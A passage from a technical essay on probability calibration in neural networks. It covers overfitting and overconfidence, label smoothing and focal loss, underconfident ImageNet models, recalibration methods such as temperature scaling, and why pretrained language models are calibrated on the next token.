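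This comparison is the strongest evidence for the overfitting explanation because it changes the supply of images but not the kind of task. When Carrell and colleagues trained on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images, the final test ECE increased roughly linearly with final test error. The bound on the gap also held for several other kinds of network and for a ten-class version of the task.

Changing the doubling example shows where both claims might come from. Suppose the network is right on 97% of the training examples instead of all of them, and on 90% of new cases. The slope of the training loss is now (confidence − 0.97), so training stops raising the logits when the confidence reaches 0.97. The training ECE is then zero and the test ECE is 0.07, the difference between the two error rates. The network is overconfident on new cases even though it hasn't memorized its training set, because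 training matched its confidence to its training accuracy.

The equivalence between smooth calibration error and the post-processing gap also applies to the training set, if we treat it as a distribution that picks a training example at random. A network is therefore nearly calibrated on the training set if no gradual correction to its predictions would noticeably lower its training loss. Training lowers this loss, so assuming that no such correction exists is a much weaker assumption than assuming the same for new data.

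The bound on the gap holds if all cases in both sets have the same confidence c, because |c − test accuracy| and |c − training accuracy| can't differ by more than the two accuracies do. With several levels of confidence, it can fail. For example, suppose a network gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and half 0.6. The two halves are right 90% and 60% of the time on training data, but both are right 75% of the time on new data. The overall accuracy is 75% on both sets, so the generalization gap is zero, yet the test ECE is 0.15.

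Ruling out such cases requires the training and test sets to resemble each other in more than their error rates. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) gives such a condition, strong distributional generalization, and proves that it makes the expected binned calibration error similar on training and test data. Carrell and colleagues instead rely on the observation that real networks seem to satisfy the simpler bound.

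If the bound usually holds, it would explain why more data, stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and stronger regularization all help calibration. Each tends to reduce the generalization gap, which is the difference between training and test error. A small gap implies a small test ECE, but a network with a large gap could still be well calibrated, for instance if its builders corrected its outputs.

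### Do too many parameters cause overconfidence?

Models can be overconfident even when they are far too small to memorize their training sets, although people often blame overconfidence on networks having more parameters than training examples. Memorizing a training set does require a flexible model, and the 2017 results on depth and width seem to support that explanation.

As we saw, logistic regression without regularization is overconfident even when it can represent the true probabilities exactly. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* also proves that when the number of inputs d and the number of examples n grow together, with d/n small, the overconfidence is roughly proportional to d/n.

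The size of the error depends on how the fitted weights differ from the true ones. Write L for the length of the true weight vector, L′ for the length of the fitted one and θ for the angle between them. For normally distributed inputs, when the model's logit is t, the true logit is

(L / L′) × cos θ × t + L × sin θ × Z

where Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution. If the fitted weights are too long or point in a slightly wrong direction, the first term is smaller than t. The second term is noise that the model can't see. Because the sigmoid flattens out at high logits, this noise lowers the average probability further.

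For example, let L = 1, L′ = 1.1 and cos θ = 0.95. When the model outputs 0.9, its logit is 2.2, but the true logit averages only 1.9, so the event happens about 87% of the time. Nearly all of this error comes from the first term.

Simulations with 100 inputs and between 400 and 10,000 examples agreed closely with the theory. The model was overconfident at every sample size, and more so with fewer examples. Logistic regression was also overconfident on 25,000 images from five of the CIFAR-10 classes, with 3,072 inputs per image. The researchers then replaced the real labels with labels drawn at random from the fitted model's probabilities and fitted a new model to them. This guaranteed that a linear model could represent the true probabilities, but the overconfidence became worse.

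Even in this setting, the fitted model isn't always overconfident. The same paper constructs an S-shaped curve to replace the sigmoid, and a matching loss, that make the fitted model slightly underconfident. In the simulations, this underconfidence appeared only for forecasts between 0.50 and 0.51.

We can't tell from the theorem whether extra parameters cause the overconfidence, because logistic regression has one weight for each input, so increasing d adds both parameters to the model and dimensions to the problem. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) separate the two in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* by using a two-layer network. The first layer computes p fixed random features of the input, and only the second layer's weights are trained. This lets them vary the number of trained parameters, p, while keeping the numbers of inputs and examples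 fixed, with twice as many examples as inputs.

They calculate how often the event happens when the model forecasts 0.75. With almost no regularization, the model is overconfident however many parameters it has, but the error is largest near the interpolation threshold, where the model becomes just flexible enough to classify every training example correctly. There the event happens only half the time, so a forecast of 0.75 gives no information about whether it will happen. Adding parameters beyond that point reduces the overconfidence. This rise and fall resembles "double descent", in which test error peaks near the same threshold and then falls again as the model grows.

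Clarté and colleagues also compare two ways to choose the strength of an L2 penalty on the weights. Choosing it to minimize test error gives the most accurate classifier, but that classifier is always overconfident. If the penalty is chosen to minimize test loss instead, accuracy is almost the same and calibration is much better, though the classifier goes from slightly overconfident to underconfident as the number of parameters grows. This agrees with the 2017 experiment on weight decay, where the best penalty for accuracy was too weak for good calibration.

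These calculations assume normally distributed inputs and a random first layer, so we can't use them to predict how a deep network that learns its own features will behave. But they show that overconfidence can fall as the number of parameters grows. The CIFAR-5m experiments suggest why parameter count is a poor guide, since similar networks were calibrated or overconfident depending on whether they were trained repeatedly on the same images. Overconfidence depends on how much better the model fits its training examples than new ones. Extra parameters often widen that difference, but not always.

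### An audit of 3D reconstruction models

A recent test looks at the same problem outside classification. In August 2026, Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, examined seven models that turn ordinary images into 3D scenes. For each pixel, these models predict a point in space and a positive number C, which their builders call confidence although it isn't a probability. Many of them train on the loss

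C × e − α log C

where e is the distance between the predicted and the true point and α is a constant.

For a group of pixels with the same C, the slope of the average loss in C is (average error − α/C), so the loss is lowest when α/C equals the average error. This is the counterpart of calibration for a predicted error, and we can check it by dividing the average error by α/C. The ratio should be 1, and a ratio above 1 means the model is overconfident.

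Across 13 datasets, the median ratio was 2.4. The models usually predicted larger errors for the pixels that were further off, but the predicted errors were too small. For several models, the ratio was highest where C was highest. For MASt3R, it rose from about 2 at the lowest levels of C to about 15 at the highest.

One possible explanation was that the builders had stopped training too early. Deng and colleagues tested this on DUSt3R, one of the seven models. They froze most of the network and trained a new final part to predict C until it minimized its training loss. The new part was calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on held-out frames.

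They also resumed training the released DUSt3R model on CO3Dv2, one of its original training datasets. The ratio started at 2.79, fell to 1.10 after about 300 updates, and then stayed between 0.91 and 1.12 for ten more epochs. They conclude that the loss quickly makes C correct for the data the model is currently training on, and that longer training would not fix the overconfidence on other data.

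Two of the other models had ratios of 1.38 and 0.98 on scenes they had trained on, and 2.34 and 6.05 on unseen scenes from the same datasets.

Deng and colleagues attribute only part of the overconfidence to overfitting to particular scenes. Their broader explanation is any change in the conditions of training, including how the model's output is rescaled before the error is measured and what counts as the true answer. For MASt3R on one dataset, the rescaling accounted for 55% to 64% of the overconfidence. One model trained on another model's outputs was nearly calibrated against those outputs, but its errors against the real scenes were 2.2 times the predicted size. Its C was close to optimal for the target used in training, but users care about the real scenes.

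## Label smoothing and other losses whose optimum is not the true probability

Many image classifiers are trained on altered labels or an altered loss, often because this improves accuracy. Such a network would not output the true probabilities even if it minimized its loss perfectly on unlimited data, and would usually be underconfident. Overfitting pushes the network toward overconfidence, so the two errors can offset each other and be hard to detect.

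### Label smoothing

Label smoothing takes a fraction a of the probability away from the recorded label and spreads it evenly over all K classes. The target for class k becomes

(1 − a) × (1 if k is the recorded label, 0 otherwise) + a/K

A common choice is a = 0.1, as in the benchmark in *probly* (2026). With 1,000 classes, the target is then 0.9001 for the recorded class and 0.0001 for every other class.

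To find the optimum, fix a description x and let p_k be the true probability of class k. Cross-entropy is minus the sum of each target times the log of the network's output. It is linear in the targets, so averaging over the possible labels just replaces each target with its average, (1 − a)p_k + a/K. These averages add up to 1, and cross-entropy is proper, so the expected loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly these numbers:

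f_k = (1 − a)p_k + a/K

With smoothing a = 0.1, K = 1,000 classes and a true probability of 0.95, the output that minimizes the loss is 0.855. Smoothing doesn't change the order of the classes, so the network still picks the most likely one.

This network fails the post-processing test for ordinary cross-entropy. Replacing each output f with (f − a/K)/(1 − a) recovers the true probability, and this correction changes slowly enough to be allowed. If we score only whether the top answer is right, correcting 0.855 to 0.95 lowers the expected cross-entropy from 0.245 to 0.199. Training doesn't make this correction because it would raise the smoothed loss.

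In a related method, label relaxation, the loss is zero whenever the predicted probabilities of the wrong classes add up to no more than a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.1, if an event is certain, every predicted probability from 0.9 to 1 is equally good, so this loss isn't strictly proper either.

### Focal loss

Focal loss keeps the original labels and changes the formula. If the network gives the recorded class a probability v, the loss is

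−(1 − v)^γ × log v

With γ = 0 this is cross-entropy. With a larger γ, the extra factor shrinks the loss on examples where the network already gives the correct class a high probability. At γ = 2 and v = 0.9, the loss is a hundredth of the cross-entropy.

We can find the optimum by minimizing the expected loss while keeping the outputs' sum at 1. At the minimum, the derivative is the same for every class, which makes each p_k proportional to v_k/φ(v_k), where

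φ(v) = (1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) × v log v

For γ = 0, φ is always 1 and the outputs equal the true probabilities. For γ = 2 and two classes with outputs 0.75 and 0.25, φ is 0.170 and 1.082, and dividing each output by its φ gives 4.40 and 0.23. The true probability of the first class is therefore 4.40/4.63, or 0.95, although a network that minimizes this loss outputs 0.75.

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. Its minimizer still picks the most likely class, but is underconfident whenever its top output lies between 0.5 and 1, apart from special cases such as an even split. It can be overconfident when there are many classes and its top output is low, and the paper gives examples with as few as five classes.

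The formula also gives a correction that needs no held-out data. In a three-class simulation, the correction brought the ECE almost to zero, while temperature scaling left a large gap between the outputs and the true probabilities.

### Mixup

Mixup trains a network on blends of two examples. It averages the pixels of two images with a random weight, and their labels with the same weight. A blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% dog photograph has a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog.

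Mixup usually keeps the cross-entropy loss but trains the network on blended images, so the optimum is defined for blends, while people use the network on ordinary images. There is no formula like the one for label smoothing, because the output on an ordinary image depends on how the network generalizes from blends. In practice, the softer targets lower the network's confidence. Averaging the predictions of several networks lowers confidence too, and *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) reports that combining the two made calibration worse. It proposes using mixup only on classes where the network tends to be overconfident.

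### How two errors can cancel

Suppose a network has 1,000 classes and gives every image the same confidence. If its top answer is right on a fraction r of the training images, training with a = 0.1 moves its confidence to 0.9r + 0.0001. Whether this is too high or too low depends on its accuracy on new images:

| Training accuracy | Confidence | Accuracy on new images | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
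| 100% | 0.90 | 80% | Overconfident by 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 90% | Calibrated |
| 95% | 0.855 | 90% | Underconfident by 0.045 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 90% | Underconfident by 0.09 |

The calibrated network in this table has memorized its training set. It looks calibrated only because the amount of smoothing happens to match its test error. With more data and less overfitting, the same smoothing would make it underconfident.

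The experiments of Charoenphakdee and colleagues fit this explanation well. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with γ from 0 to 3. The value that gave the best calibration was 0 for a network with 8 layers, 1 for 20 layers and 2 for 110 layers. It was 3 when they trained the largest network on a tenth of the images. So the more likely a network was to overfit, the more bias towards underconfidence it needed.

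The results of their correction formula fit the same explanation. It greatly improved the ECE on SVHN, which has more training images. On CIFAR-10 it made the ECE of a 110-layer network worse, presumably because it removed the underconfidence that had been offsetting the overfitting. When they added label smoothing to focal loss, the uncorrected ECE rose sharply with γ, as we'd expect from two biases in the same direction. On most of the 30 other datasets they tried, focal loss did worse than cross-entropy.

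Label smoothing can also reduce calibration error, though other methods sometimes reduce it more. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), label smoothing cut the ECE of an Inception-v4 network on ImageNet from 0.071 to 0.035, but temperature scaling without smoothing cut it to 0.022. In *On Mixup Training* (2019), label smoothing reduced both calibration error and overconfidence on ImageNet. Mixup did better than label smoothing for a ResNeXt-101, but not for a smaller ResNet-50.

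### The picture in 2021

The 2017 results suggested that image classifiers were becoming less calibrated as they became more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested this on 180 models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Several recent families were accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet. Two of the best were MLP-Mixer and vision transformers (ViT), which process an image as a sequence of patches. Neither relies on convolutions, the small sliding filters used in ResNets. BiT, a family of ResNets pretrained on large image collections, also did well compared with older networks.

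Within most families, the larger models still had a slightly higher ECE but made fewer mistakes. For instance, a large ViT had a test error of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, against 19.4% and 0.010 for a smaller one. Minderer and colleagues also compared the costs for a user who can refer low-confidence cases to a human. The more accurate model was the better choice for most realistic costs and referral rates.

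More pretraining data made BiT models more accurate but had no consistent effect on their calibration. After temperature scaling, a BiT ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.0185 when pretrained on 1.3 million images, 0.0182 with 12.8 million and 0.0185 with 300 million. Longer pretraining made calibration slightly worse. Neither model size nor pretraining explained the differences between model families, so Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture was probably a major factor. They speculated that doing without convolutions helps.

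That last step looks doubtful. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, added ConvNeXt to the comparison, a convolutional network that uses many of the design and training choices found in transformers. All the models were pretrained on the same large dataset and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The most accurate convolutional network was better calibrated on ImageNet than the most accurate transformer, and neither type was consistently better on other data. Architecture may still matter, but avoiding convolutions can't be the whole explanation.

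Minderer and colleagues also trained EfficientNet-B4 networks with different amounts of label smoothing and tested them on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet pictures with blur, noise and other corruptions at five levels of severity. Before any correction, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE at every level, but the best amount depended on the severity. After temperature scaling on clean images, the networks trained without smoothing were best calibrated at every level. They therefore advise training without label smoothing and rescaling the logits afterwards.

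EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only model family in the study trained with label smoothing, was strongly underconfident, while most of the other models were slightly overconfident.

### Underconfident models on ImageNet

Four years later, underconfidence no longer looked like an exception. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet and the transformers ViT and Swin). The paper has appeared under two subtitles, one about "foundation models" and one about "model advances and domain shifts".

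On ImageNet, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. The newer models were underconfident, whereas the older models tended to be overconfident.

This kind of miscalibration was easy to fix on ordinary ImageNet images. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021, but hardly changed Swin's. Two corrections more flexible than temperature scaling worked better on all six models.

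### Other images, before and after correction

As the corruptions in ImageNet-C became more severe, the older models' ECE rose, as in earlier studies, but the newer models' ECE fell even though they made more mistakes. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, the newer models' ECE also fell, by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because an older network got them wrong, the newer models' ECE stayed roughly stable and the older models' rose substantially.

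Hekler and colleagues attribute this to another cancellation. On unfamiliar images, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence, which offsets the newer models' underconfidence. Suppose a network is right on 86% of clean images with an average confidence of 77%. On blurred images, it might be right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 65%, so it looks calibrated. If we had first raised its average confidence on clean images to 86%, its average confidence on the blurred ones might be 75%, which is too high.

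Corrections fitted on clean images sometimes made calibration worse on shifted images. For EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE above that of the uncorrected model by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth. All the other corrections also worsened EVA's calibration at these levels, and even on ImageNet-V2. For ConvNeXt, the corrections improved calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. ResNet and ViT, which were not underconfident like the other two models, improved on both datasets.

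Minderer and colleagues had seen the same pattern in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent and argued that it doesn't mean a model is more robust, because such a model is tuned to a high level of corruption and does worse on clean images. That explains much of the result for the newer models, but probably not all of it, because after correction they still had a lower ECE than the older ones, even on severely altered images.

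The ImageNet results also didn't carry over well to medicine. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT on breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. The datasets ranged from 780 to about 109,000 images. On all four datasets, the two convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers, regardless of generation. Corrections worked about as well on the skin images as on ImageNet, but less well on the other three.

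When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin images, every model's ECE rose along with its error, including ConvNeXt's and BEiT's. Those two architectures' ECE had fallen on corrupted ImageNet images. Hekler and colleagues infer that the earlier fall came from training, particularly pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, and not from the architecture.

### Where the underconfidence comes from

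Hekler and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't isolate the cause. It used one ready-made version of each model on ImageNet, and the models differed in architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularization.

There seems to be no direct replication, but some earlier results are consistent with the finding. Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) found in *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* that ViT-B/16 and Swin-T were underconfident on ImageNet, while two convolutional networks were overconfident. In their explanation, the transformer's internal representation followed a curved path as they changed an image step by step, and this hid a nearby boundary between classes. Being close to a boundary fits with low confidence, but doesn't explain why training put the images there. Hekler and colleagues also tested a ViT-B/16 and counted it among the older, typically overconfident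 models, which suggests that architecture alone doesn't determine whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

*On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021) compares small transformers with convolutional networks of similar accuracy. In most confidence bins, the transformers' accuracy was higher than their confidence. On CIFAR-10, where both were about 95% accurate, a transformer had an ECE of 7.9% and a ResNet 2.7%. On CIFAR-100, where both were about 77% accurate, the transformer had the lower ECE, at 5.7% compared with 12.7%. A bias towards underconfidence would produce this pattern if it worsened calibration where there was little overfitting and improved it where there was a lot.

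Large pretrained models aren't underconfident in every field. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that those that forecast time series were neither systematically overconfident nor underconfident.

I would guess that altered targets cause much of the image models' underconfidence. A network that reached the optimum for label smoothing with a = 0.1 and was right on 86.2% of images would have an average confidence of about 0.776. That is 0.086 too low, close to ConvNeXt's ECE of 0.094. The match could be a coincidence, because mixup, other augmentation or the architecture might lower confidence by a similar amount. To find out, someone would have to train the same network on the same images with and without each of these.

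## Correcting the output after training

Engineers can correct a network's probabilities without retraining it. They freeze the network, find a function of its output that lowers a proper loss on held-out data, and apply that function to every later prediction. This is called recalibration. The data must be held out because a network that overfits is often calibrated on its training set, where no correction would seem to help.

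We saw that the best possible correction reduces squared loss by exactly its calibration part. Berta and colleagues prove that the same holds for every proper loss and any number of classes, and that the refinement error remains. But a finite held-out set isn't enough to choose reliably among all functions. If every held-out case has a different forecast, a function that maps each forecast to the recorded label has zero loss on that set but is useless on new cases. Engineers therefore search a small family of corrections, and the choice of family determines which errors they can repair.

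### Temperature scaling

The most common family has a single parameter, the temperature T:

1. Run the trained network on the held-out cases and record its logits.
2. Find the T above 0 for which dividing all the logits by T gives the lowest cross-entropy on those cases.
3. Divide the logits of every new case by this T before applying the sigmoid or softmax.

Suppose a yes-or-no classifier gives its own answer a logit of 4, or a probability of 0.98, in every held-out case but is right 88% of the time. The best temperature is then about 2. Dividing the logit by 2 lowers the probability to 0.88 and the cross-entropy from 0.498 to 0.367. An underconfident network needs a temperature below 1, which makes its logits larger.

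With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Dividing the logits by a temperature of T = 2 changes the probabilities to 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes, so the accuracy stays the same.

Finding T is easy because cross-entropy is convex in 1/T. Its slope therefore changes sign only once, and Berta and colleagues find that point with 30 steps of bisection. If the network gets every held-out case right, the best T would be zero and every confidence would become 1. To prevent this, they mix in a little of the uniform distribution, with weight 1/(N + 1) for N held-out cases.

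### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling only rescales the logit, so it can't change a yes-or-no forecast of 0.5, whose logit is zero. If the event happens in only 30% of those cases, the logit has to shift by −0.85. Platt scaling (1999) can make this shift because it replaces the logit t with at + b, where a and b are both fitted.

We can work out when one or two numbers are enough. Suppose that the logits in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, centred at 3 for one class and −3 for the other, and that the classes are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the true logit of a case with logit t is then

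(3 − (−3)) × t / 3² = 2t/3

Dividing by T = 1.5 therefore removes all the calibration error. If the first class is nine times as common as the second, the true logit is 2t/3 + 2.2. Platt scaling can add the 2.2, but dividing by T can't. Berta and colleagues prove the general result for linear classifiers when the data in each of the two classes is normally distributed.

Neither method helps when the errors have a different shape. For example, the best logistic regression for two overlapping uniform classes was overconfident in the middle of its range and underconfident at both ends. Training had already found the best slope and constant for its logit, so Platt scaling would return a = 1 and b = 0, leaving the predictions unchanged.

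Isotonic regression could repair that model. It searches all functions that never decrease, and finds the one with the lowest squared loss on the held-out data:

1. Sort the held-out cases by forecast, and start with each label as its own block.
2. Wherever a block's average is higher than the next block's, merge the two and use their common average.
3. Repeat until the averages never decrease.

If the labels, sorted by forecast, are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the method merges the second and third cases and gives corrected forecasts of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. With enough data, it would replace the middle forecasts of the logistic regression with 0.5 and the rest with 0 or 1. These are the true probabilities, so the cross-entropy would fall from 0.424 to 0.347.

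In the five-case example, two cases at the top were enough to produce a forecast of 1, and cross-entropy is infinite if such a forecast is ever wrong. Berta and colleagues had to smooth isotonic regression's outputs to prevent this, but it still did considerably worse than temperature scaling when they corrected boosted trees.

Isotonic regression also can't reverse the order of forecasts. In the two-case example with swapped forecasts, where the event always happens at 0.49 and never at 0.51, it merges the two into 0.5. The result is calibrated but no longer distinguishes the two cases.

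### The results of 2017

Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling as a calibration method in 2017 and compared it with several alternatives. One was matrix scaling, which multiplies the vector of logits by a fitted matrix and adds a constant to each. The table gives the ECE of some of their networks before and after correction:

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Isotonic | Matrix |
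| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 4.99% | 25.49% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.81% | 1.00% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% | 4.77% | did not converge |
| 20 News, averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% | 5.52% | 9.10% |
| Reuters, averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% | 1.15% | 1.58% |

Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so its failure on CIFAR-100 must come from overfitting. With 100 classes, it has 10,100 parameters, which were fitted on a held-out set of 5,000 images. With 10 classes, it has 110 parameters and did almost as well as temperature scaling.

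Guo and colleagues also tried a separate scale for each class, and the fitted scales were nearly equal. They concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was "intrinsically low dimensional". That fits the overfitting explanation, in which training inflates all the logits together. Their conclusion may not hold for networks with other kinds of error. In the 2025 comparison by Hekler and colleagues, the more flexible corrections did better on all six image models.

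### How much a correction leaves behind

Fitting a temperature reduces the loss only as far as adjusting that one parameter can. A network can have a fitted temperature of exactly 1 and still be badly calibrated, as with the logistic regression above. To measure how much further the loss could fall, we would have to try a wider family of corrections, such as the gradual ones used to define the post-processing gap.

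*Probability Bounding* (Atarashi, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a guarantee for a different correction. The method fits a lower and an upper limit for the probabilities by minimizing loss on held-out data. With two classes and an upper limit of 0.95, a forecast of 0.999 becomes 0.95 and one of 0.8 stays the same. This helps when a network is overconfident in its most extreme forecasts, but not when its top answers are underconfident, because the limits never raise the highest probability.

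For two classes and cross-entropy, they prove that with high probability the smooth calibration error on new cases satisfies

smCE² ≤ ½ × (logit gap left on the held-out data) + C/√N

where N is the number of held-out cases. The first term is the earlier bound on calibration error, with the held-out data in place of the population. We can compute it, and it is large if the limits have left behind an error that another gradual correction could fix. The second term covers the chance that the held-out cases are unrepresentative. C shrinks as the limits get tighter, since they cap how much the loss can vary.

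The constants make the guarantee too loose for most uses. With forecasts limited to between 0.05 and 0.95 and a 5% chance of failure, C is about 300. The number of held-out cases must then be more than about 90,000 for the bound to fall below 1, the largest possible error. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would require nearly 900 million cases, even if the first term were zero.

### Refine first, then calibrate

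Engineers who plan to correct the output can also choose a better epoch at which to stop training. The usual rule, early stopping, uses the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. That loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, and Berta and colleagues show that the two often reach their minimums at different epochs.

The bell-curve example helps explain why. The distance between the two centres divided by the standard deviation, here 6/3 = 2, measures how well the logits separate the classes. This ratio determines the refinement error, and multiplying all the logits by the same number doesn't change it. Calibration also depends on the scale of the logits, and is perfect only when the standard deviation equals the ratio. Training doesn't guarantee that the standard deviation and the ratio will be equal on new cases. In image classifiers, the network typically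 keeps learning to separate the classes after its logits have become too large.

Suppose the validation losses are as follows:

| Epoch | Calibration error | Refinement error | Validation loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Early stopping picks epoch 100, which minimizes neither the calibration error nor the rest of the loss. If temperature scaling then removes all the calibration error, the final loss is 0.40, compared with 0.36 if training had stopped at epoch 200.

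We can't observe the refinement error directly, so Berta and colleagues fit a temperature after every epoch and keep the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling. This loss isn't an exact estimate of refinement error, because it includes any miscalibration that a temperature can't fix, but it does measure the loss the user will end up with.

They tested the rule on two kinds of image network, training each ten times per dataset. The table shows the average test cross-entropy. Both columns include temperature scaling at the end, so the difference comes only from the choice of epoch:

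| Dataset and network | Lowest validation loss | Lowest loss after scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| SVHN, Wide ResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The gains were about 2% to 4% on the CIFAR datasets and close to zero on SVHN. On CIFAR-100 the accuracy hardly changed, but the ECE after correction fell from about 0.02 to 0.016 for both networks. Stopping on the Brier score, which doesn't require fitting a temperature, worked about as well on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

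Berta and colleagues also tried the rule on 196 tabular datasets, with boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. It helped on most of the larger datasets, but the results were noisy on datasets with fewer than about 10,000 cases. A dataset of that size left 1,600 cases for validation.

In calculations for regularized logistic regression, where the penalty's strength takes the place of the epoch, refinement could reach its best value before calibration did when only a few inputs were informative. Choosing the penalty by refinement lowered the final loss whichever came first, by up to 25% when the two were best at very different penalty strengths.

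### Small samples, groups and new conditions

Every correction is affected by sampling error in its held-out data. With 100 held-out cases and a true accuracy of 88%, the observed accuracy will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, and in the single-logit example the corrected confidence will be off by the same amount. Isotonic regression has this kind of error at every step of its function, and it estimates each step from only some of the cases.

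More data won't help when errors differ between groups of inputs, as with the disease-risk predictor that was calibrated over all patients but not over a small group. Any function of the output gives the same number to all patients with the same forecast, regardless of group. Berta and colleagues call the resulting loss the grouping loss. It is the lost information in the earlier split of the refinement error. If we know the groups, we can fit a separate correction to each, but the correction then depends on the input as well as the output, and each group needs its own held-out cases.

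Guo and colleagues assume that the training, held-out and test cases all come from the same distribution. If the distribution changes, the fitted temperature may be wrong. Hekler and colleagues found that for some of the newer image models, correction using clean images made calibration worse on altered ones.

### When annotators disagree

Held-out labels can also describe the wrong event, because datasets often record only the majority vote of several annotators. If 70% of them see a cat in a blurry picture and 30% see a dog, the recorded label is "cat". A confidence of 1 in "cat" then minimizes cross-entropy on that label, although a randomly chosen annotator would agree only 70% of the time.

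Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* with three clusters of artificial data, one of which has a 70/30 split. Temperature scaling on majority labels gave T = 0.62, which raised the network's confidence. ECE against majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while ECE against labels drawn from the annotators' distribution rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

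They found a similar problem on CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 images. They used half the images to correct a ResNet-50 and the other half to test it:

| Labels used to fit the temperature | T | ECE against annotators' labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (uncorrected) | 1 | 4.97% |
| Majority vote | 2.03 | 4.29% |
| All annotations | 3.18 | 1.51% |
| One random annotation per image | 3.14 | 1.45% |

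One random annotation per image is enough because cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the expected loss on that annotation equals the loss on the annotators' full distribution. With thousands of images, the chance differences average out. By contrast, a more flexible correction fitted to majority labels had an ECE of 4.46%, slightly worse than temperature scaling on the same labels.

The effect was larger on ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. For one language model, the ECE was 27.8% before correction, 10.6% after fitting a temperature to majority labels and 2.8% after fitting it to single random annotations. Tao and colleagues also report large gains on two sets of skin images, but this evidence is weaker because they generated the annotations from assumed rates of confusion between diagnoses.

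One proposal for when only majority votes are available is to smooth the labels by the network's average uncertainty about them. This lowered the ECE by between 9% and 77% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. The method relies on the network's uncertainty matching the annotators' disagreement, and for one skin-image model it gave a temperature of 3.98, where the full annotations gave 2.68.

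Which labels to use depends on what the probability is supposed to mean. A temperature fitted to individual annotations makes the confidence match the chance that a random annotator would agree with the prediction. For a skin lesion, a doctor may care more about what a biopsy would find, and even unanimous annotators can be wrong about that.

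## Why pretrained language models are calibrated on the next token

A language model starts out as a classifier trained on a proper loss. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The beginning of the text is the description x, the token that follows is the label, and every token in the vocabulary is a class. Base models, which have had only this training, are usually well calibrated, although they are far larger than the overconfident image classifiers of 2017. The most likely reason is that they are trained on most of their text only once.

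### One pass through the text

If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after "The capital of France is", and "Paris" does come next, its cross-entropy on that token is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. Training adds up these losses over a text with tokens w₁ to wₙ:

−ln p(w₁) − ln p(w₂ | w₁) − … − ln p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) = −ln p(whole text)

Lowering the next-token loss is therefore the same as raising the probability the model assigns to whole texts. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains calibration by the ideal result of this process, a model whose probabilities match those of the data. But real models don't match the data that closely, so we need an explanation that also holds far from the minimum loss.

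A language model trained in a single pass over a large collection of text computes its loss on each batch before that batch has influenced its parameters, whereas an image classifier may train on the same pictures a hundred times. The language model's loss on each batch is therefore an unbiased estimate of the population loss, and each update follows an estimate of the population loss's gradient.

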